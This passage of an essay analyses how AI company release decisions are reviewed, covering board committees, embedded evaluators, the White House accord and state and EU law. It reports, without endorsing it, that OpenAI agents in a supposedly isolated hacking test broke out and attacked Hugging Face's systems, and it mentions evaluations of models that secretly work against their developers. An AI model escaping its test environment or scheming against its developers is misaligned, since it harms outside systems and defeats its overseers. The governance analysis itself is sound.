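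A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, was written in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. But the judgement of whether a model has reached a dangerous level is "holistic", so a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome has some freedom in how to weigh the evidence.

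The board committee has an advantage over most of the other arrangements, in which a financial motive for approving a release would break no rule. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that this excludes the financial interests of shareholders. A director who approved a risky release to raise the share price would therefore break the commitment even if the model turned out to be safe.

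The committee can also require safeguards or stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Like the number of refusals by the British surveillance commissioners, the number of requested delays means little without knowing how many releases deserved one. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff. Every director of the controlling nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and the two newest ran businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

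The rules have also lagged behind the models. In September 2026 the coalition observed that the Preparedness Framework had not changed since April 2025. By then OpenAI had placed its Astra model at the "critical" level for hacking ability, for which the framework set out no specific safeguards. The company had promised in August to rewrite the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. However, it said only that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, so it is unclear whether every release reaches either body.

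### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Since version 3, the company has committed to publishing Risk Reports every three to six months. These reports assess the danger from its models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that they also give the company's reasons for continuing to develop and deploy those models.

Anthropic's management can normally proceed without outside approval. The main exception is when a decision rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little to the danger competitors' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust's members own no shares in Anthropic and can appoint directors.

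An extra check makes sense here because a company worried about losing customers would turn first to marginal risk as a respectable argument for release. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. At both companies, a rival's launch can be a legitimate reason to go ahead, so a reviewer can infer very little about motive from a memo that mentions rivals.

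Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the model meets a very high standard of capability and the company has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the Trust can also request a review and must approve the company's choice of reviewer. The reviewers see the report with few or no redactions and publish an assessment of the company's "reasoning and decision-making", as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises it. No other company review covers reasons so explicitly. But the reviewers are assessing whether the report's argument is sound, and an executive can approve a sound argument for self-interested reasons.

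Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, relies on internal review. When a model reaches a critical capability level, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable, and a corporate governance body must judge it adequate before an external launch. The revision extended these reviews to some large internal deployments. Nobody outside Google has a veto, and the framework has no provision for those who approve a launch to disclose what they stand to gain from it.

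### The evaluators who moved in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, independent experts who would work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Employees can read internal messages and hear why a deadline moved, so similar access could have given outsiders their first regular view of the companies' deliberations.

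The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their own conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

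Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Self-interest could lead an Accenture manager who hopes for more work from Anthropic to soften a report, just as it could lead an Anthropic manager to hurry a release.

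OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is studying misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is mainly helping OpenAI's researchers with training.

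Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation takes no payment from OpenAI and will publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the board committee an unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work in public. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable.

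The terms give assessors much less access to deliberations. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

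Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule keeps office gossip out of what Apollo publishes, but it works better for technical facts than for motives. Apollo could confirm a remark about a faulty test by running the test, but the only other evidence for a remark about the chief executive's worries may be in the Slack messages.

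thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A second Transluce assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to the subject of motives, because OpenAI intends to share information on how test results influence its release decisions.

Employees may also hesitate to speak to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who saw three colleagues dismissed will be more careful with an assessor.

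### Six days at OpenAI

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had already shown how much a review depends on the access a company gives. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face's systems during what was meant to be an isolated test of their hacking skills. OpenAI let three researchers investigate on site, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

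The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so the researchers had to delegate much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even so, few people outside an AI company had ever seen so much of its internal material, and the public learned a good deal from the published report about how the original agents cooperated.

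The investigation concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but OpenAI staff also made important decisions. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the fault and resumed testing three days later. Staff may have underestimated the problem, or they may have wanted to keep a launch on schedule. To find out which, investigators would need the staff's messages from those three days and an account of who asked for the tests to resume.

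### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarised it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. The full text, quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), commits each company to monitor its models and have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives both sets of findings.

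The auditor must assess whether controls are "operating as intended", so it could approve a release process in which every control worked but executives still chose the date to suit themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own. The board committee could be more useful because directors are entitled to ask managers for their reasons, though the accord doesn't direct them to.

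### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to meet this law, and a company that faces fines for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that this has already happened, because this newer framework makes some outside input optional and mostly leaves out models that only OpenAI's staff use.

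SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns serious safety risks when they report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who knows only that the chief executive hurried a launch to please investors may not be protected in reporting it, since a selfish motive isn't in itself a violation or a danger.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits from 2028. If those audits follow the usual corporate pattern, the developer will hire the auditor, who will compare the developer's conduct with its published framework.

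Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813 originally proposed that the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection from lawsuits for developers whose models passed. Developers could have chosen their certifier, so a strict certifier could have lost customers to a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill proposed giving auditors access to a company's deliberations.

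The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to explain their reasons more fully than the other reviews do. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model. In the report, the company must justify accepting the risks, state when that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed. The company writes this description itself and usually doesn't have to publish it. However, the AI Office can request further documents, and a false description would be risky if the company's emails later came out.

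On the four points that matter most for detecting motives, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Can the reviewer see deliberations? | Who appoints and pays the reviewer? | Does the mandate cover reasons? | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | It can ask, but has no known staff | OpenAI's nonprofit | Yes, since only the mission may count in safety decisions | Rarely |
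| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Only as far as the report describes them | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Yes, but mainly the stated reasoning | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's internal review | Depends on what colleagues share | Google | Mainly the safety case | In part |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Approved staff and selected files, no Slack | OpenAI selects them; Transluce takes no payment | Mostly models' behaviour | Yes, with redactions |
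| Faculty at Anthropic | Promised access like an employee's, details unsettled | Anthropic | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | Mostly agents' records, over six days | OpenAI granted access | The agents' reasoning | Yes |
| White House accord auditor | Not specified | Each company selects its own | No, only whether controls work | Not required |
| California and New York laws | Not routinely | State officials | Mostly compliance and incidents | Frameworks are; most incident reports are not |
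| EU code of practice | The company's own description | The EU | In part | Mostly not |

### A release three weeks before a share sale

Suppose an AI company plans four weeks of safety tests for a new model. The banks handling its first public share sale then set a date, and executives cut the tests to one week so that the model can launch before it. The release memo doesn't mention the share sale. It states, truthfully, that the model passed every test the company ran, that it closely resembles an earlier model with a good record, and that monitoring will catch most problems after launch.

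The memo can be sound and still rest on much less evidence. If the model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 test runs on average, and four weeks would have allowed 3,000 runs, those runs would have had a 95% chance of catching the behaviour at least once. With 750 runs, the chance is 53%. In either case, a company that saw no dangerous behaviour could honestly report that.

Under OpenAI's arrangements, the advisory group would see that three weeks of tests were missing and could recommend finishing them, but the leadership could reject the advice. The board committee could hold the model back. Its members would know about the missing tests and, as directors, the date of the share sale, without having to investigate. But those who also sit on the company's board would have approved the sale. If the attorneys general later suspected that shareholders' money had influenced the release,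 they would need evidence that someone had considered the money.

A careful reader of an Anthropic-style Risk Report might notice that the tests were shorter than last time. An outside reviewer, if the rules required one, would ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion, and would probably accept a cautiously worded memo. Google DeepMind's reviewers would judge a similar document. They could ask about the launch date as colleagues, but they work for the company that wants to launch.

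Embedded assessors would be more likely to spot the change, at least if they were there that month and their agreement covered those tests. Transluce, for example, is examining how thorough OpenAI's tests are. If an employee then told an Apollo researcher that the bankers' date was the reason for the change, Apollo could not publish that without the company's confirmation or independent proof, although it could report that the company had declined to confirm it. The accord's auditor would find nothing wrong if company policy lets a manager decide how long tests last, because the control would have operated as intended.

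California could act if the company had promised four weeks in its published framework, so companies have a good reason not to promise a specific number. The EU's AI Office would receive a description of the decision, which might include a statement that the leadership had considered the safety team's advice. Both California and the AI Office might learn more if something went wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If that case reaches discovery, the state's lawyers could obtain messages that embedded assessors are not allowed to read.

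Several of these reviewers could therefore learn that the tests were shorter, but hardly any could learn why. The shorter tests are still some evidence that a share sale drove the decision. Suppose a company would cut its tests in 60% of cases where a share sale was decisive, and in 20% of other cases for ordinary reasons such as faster computers. A reviewer who initially saw a 30% chance that the sale was decisive should raise that estimate to about 56% on learning of the cut. The sound memo should not change the estimate if a company would write one in either case.

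### Fixing the reasons before the results

The most promising reform would require the company to write down, before testing begins, which tests it will run, for how long, what results would stop the release, and what would justify a change of plan. It would give a dated copy to someone outside management, such as the board committee or an embedded assessor. The timing matters because people in the hiring experiments described earlier tended to adjust the criteria to fit the candidate they already wanted. In the imagined case, the company would have had to record the cut in testing from four weeks to one on the day it happened, with a reason, and the reviewer could have compared that date with the date of the bankers' letter.

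New models are unpredictable, so a test can turn out to be useless or a new danger can appear halfway through, and a company held to its original plan would waste time on the wrong questions. Allowing the company to change the plan, provided that it records and dates each change, lets it respond to these surprises. But the company could also fill the original plan with easy tests, so somebody independent still has to judge whether that plan was demanding enough. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which outside evaluators keep their test questions secret so that a company cannot prepare for them, though the company could still shorten the test.

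### Dissent, shareholdings and recusal

A rule could also require release memos to include any objection from the people who tested the model, with their names and the leadership's reply. Such a rule at Morton Thiokol would have put the engineers' objection in front of NASA before the Challenger launch. It would take almost no effort to follow, and it would make it harder for managers to claim later that nobody warned them.

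But people would soon start writing with later readers in mind, much as the Federal Reserve's committee members grew more guarded once they expected publication. An AI company's lawyers might also encourage staff to raise concerns by phone, because a written objection could become evidence in a lawsuit. Letting employees send objections directly and confidentially to the board committee would reduce the pressure from colleagues, though a court could still order the company to hand the objections over. Some dissent would also be for show, because an employee can protect their reputation by objecting to every release.

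Disclosure of financial stakes is easier to enforce. A publicly traded company must already reveal how many shares its directors and top executives own, but not how many the members of a safety advisory group own. Nearly everyone at an AI company owns shares, so a useful disclosure would need more detail, such as whether a bonus depends on launching by December.

Disclosure can also backfire. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. The advisers may have felt entitled to exaggerate once they had warned people. A reviewer who has seen many releases would probably discount such advice better than those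 participants did, but the experiment is still a good reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

Recusal means that anyone with a large personal stake stays out of the decision, so nobody has to prove what an executive was thinking. In an AI company, however, it could exclude almost everyone who understands the model. The practical version leaves executives in charge of preparing a release and gives final approval to people who own no shares and have no bonus at risk, such as the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. These approvers would depend on what the executives told them, as second signers usually do, and some might still bend the rules for colleagues who stood to gain, as some partners did in the die-rolling experiments.

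### Protecting the people who know

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about motive because they hear why a plan changed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff report suspected breaches anonymously to a designated officer, and SB 53 requires large developers to have their own anonymous reporting channel. Lawmakers could extend this protection to reports that a personal or commercial interest changed a safety decision, even if the decision broke no rule. They could also protect conversations with an embedded evaluator.

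Companies would reasonably object that this invites leaks. An evaluator who learns how a company trains its models holds information worth a lot of money, and some employees would describe an ordinary commercial disagreement as a safety complaint. According to Reuters, the companies discussed with evaluators having company employees watch them work. This might protect secrets, but few people would speak frankly about their boss with a colleague listening. The talks also covered forbidding evaluators to work for two rivals at once, which protects much of the same information and discourages candour less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among its protocols.

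### An auditor on the staff

The White House accord's internal team could become more like an inspector general for releases. Its auditors could read Slack, compare the approved memo with earlier drafts, and examine a random sample of launches rather than only those that caused a scandal. Trade secrets would be much less of an obstacle because the auditors already work for the company. In the imagined case, they could find the bankers' letter and the changed test plan within a day.

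The auditors would also be employees, and probably shareholders, and the company could reorganise their team if they became inconvenient. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right. An audit team would be safer if the board committee appointed its head for a fixed term, paid the team in cash instead of shares, and published the reasons for any dismissal. The removal of US inspectors general in 2025 showed that such rules are more likely to delay a determined superior than to stop one.

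Money is a smaller obstacle for the companies than for outside reviewers. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on AI safety over five years, while most evaluators are small nonprofits. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the relationship between evaluators and companies as lopsided, and nobody has settled who should pay the evaluators. A levy on AI developers, collected and distributed by a public body, would let evaluators refuse a company's terms without losing their income. Delay is a more serious problem than money. A thorough reading of the messages behind a release could take weeks, and a company that waited would fall behind any competitor that did not. For most releases, it would make sense for auditors to read the messages after launch, and to require the reading beforehand only when a mistake could not be undone.
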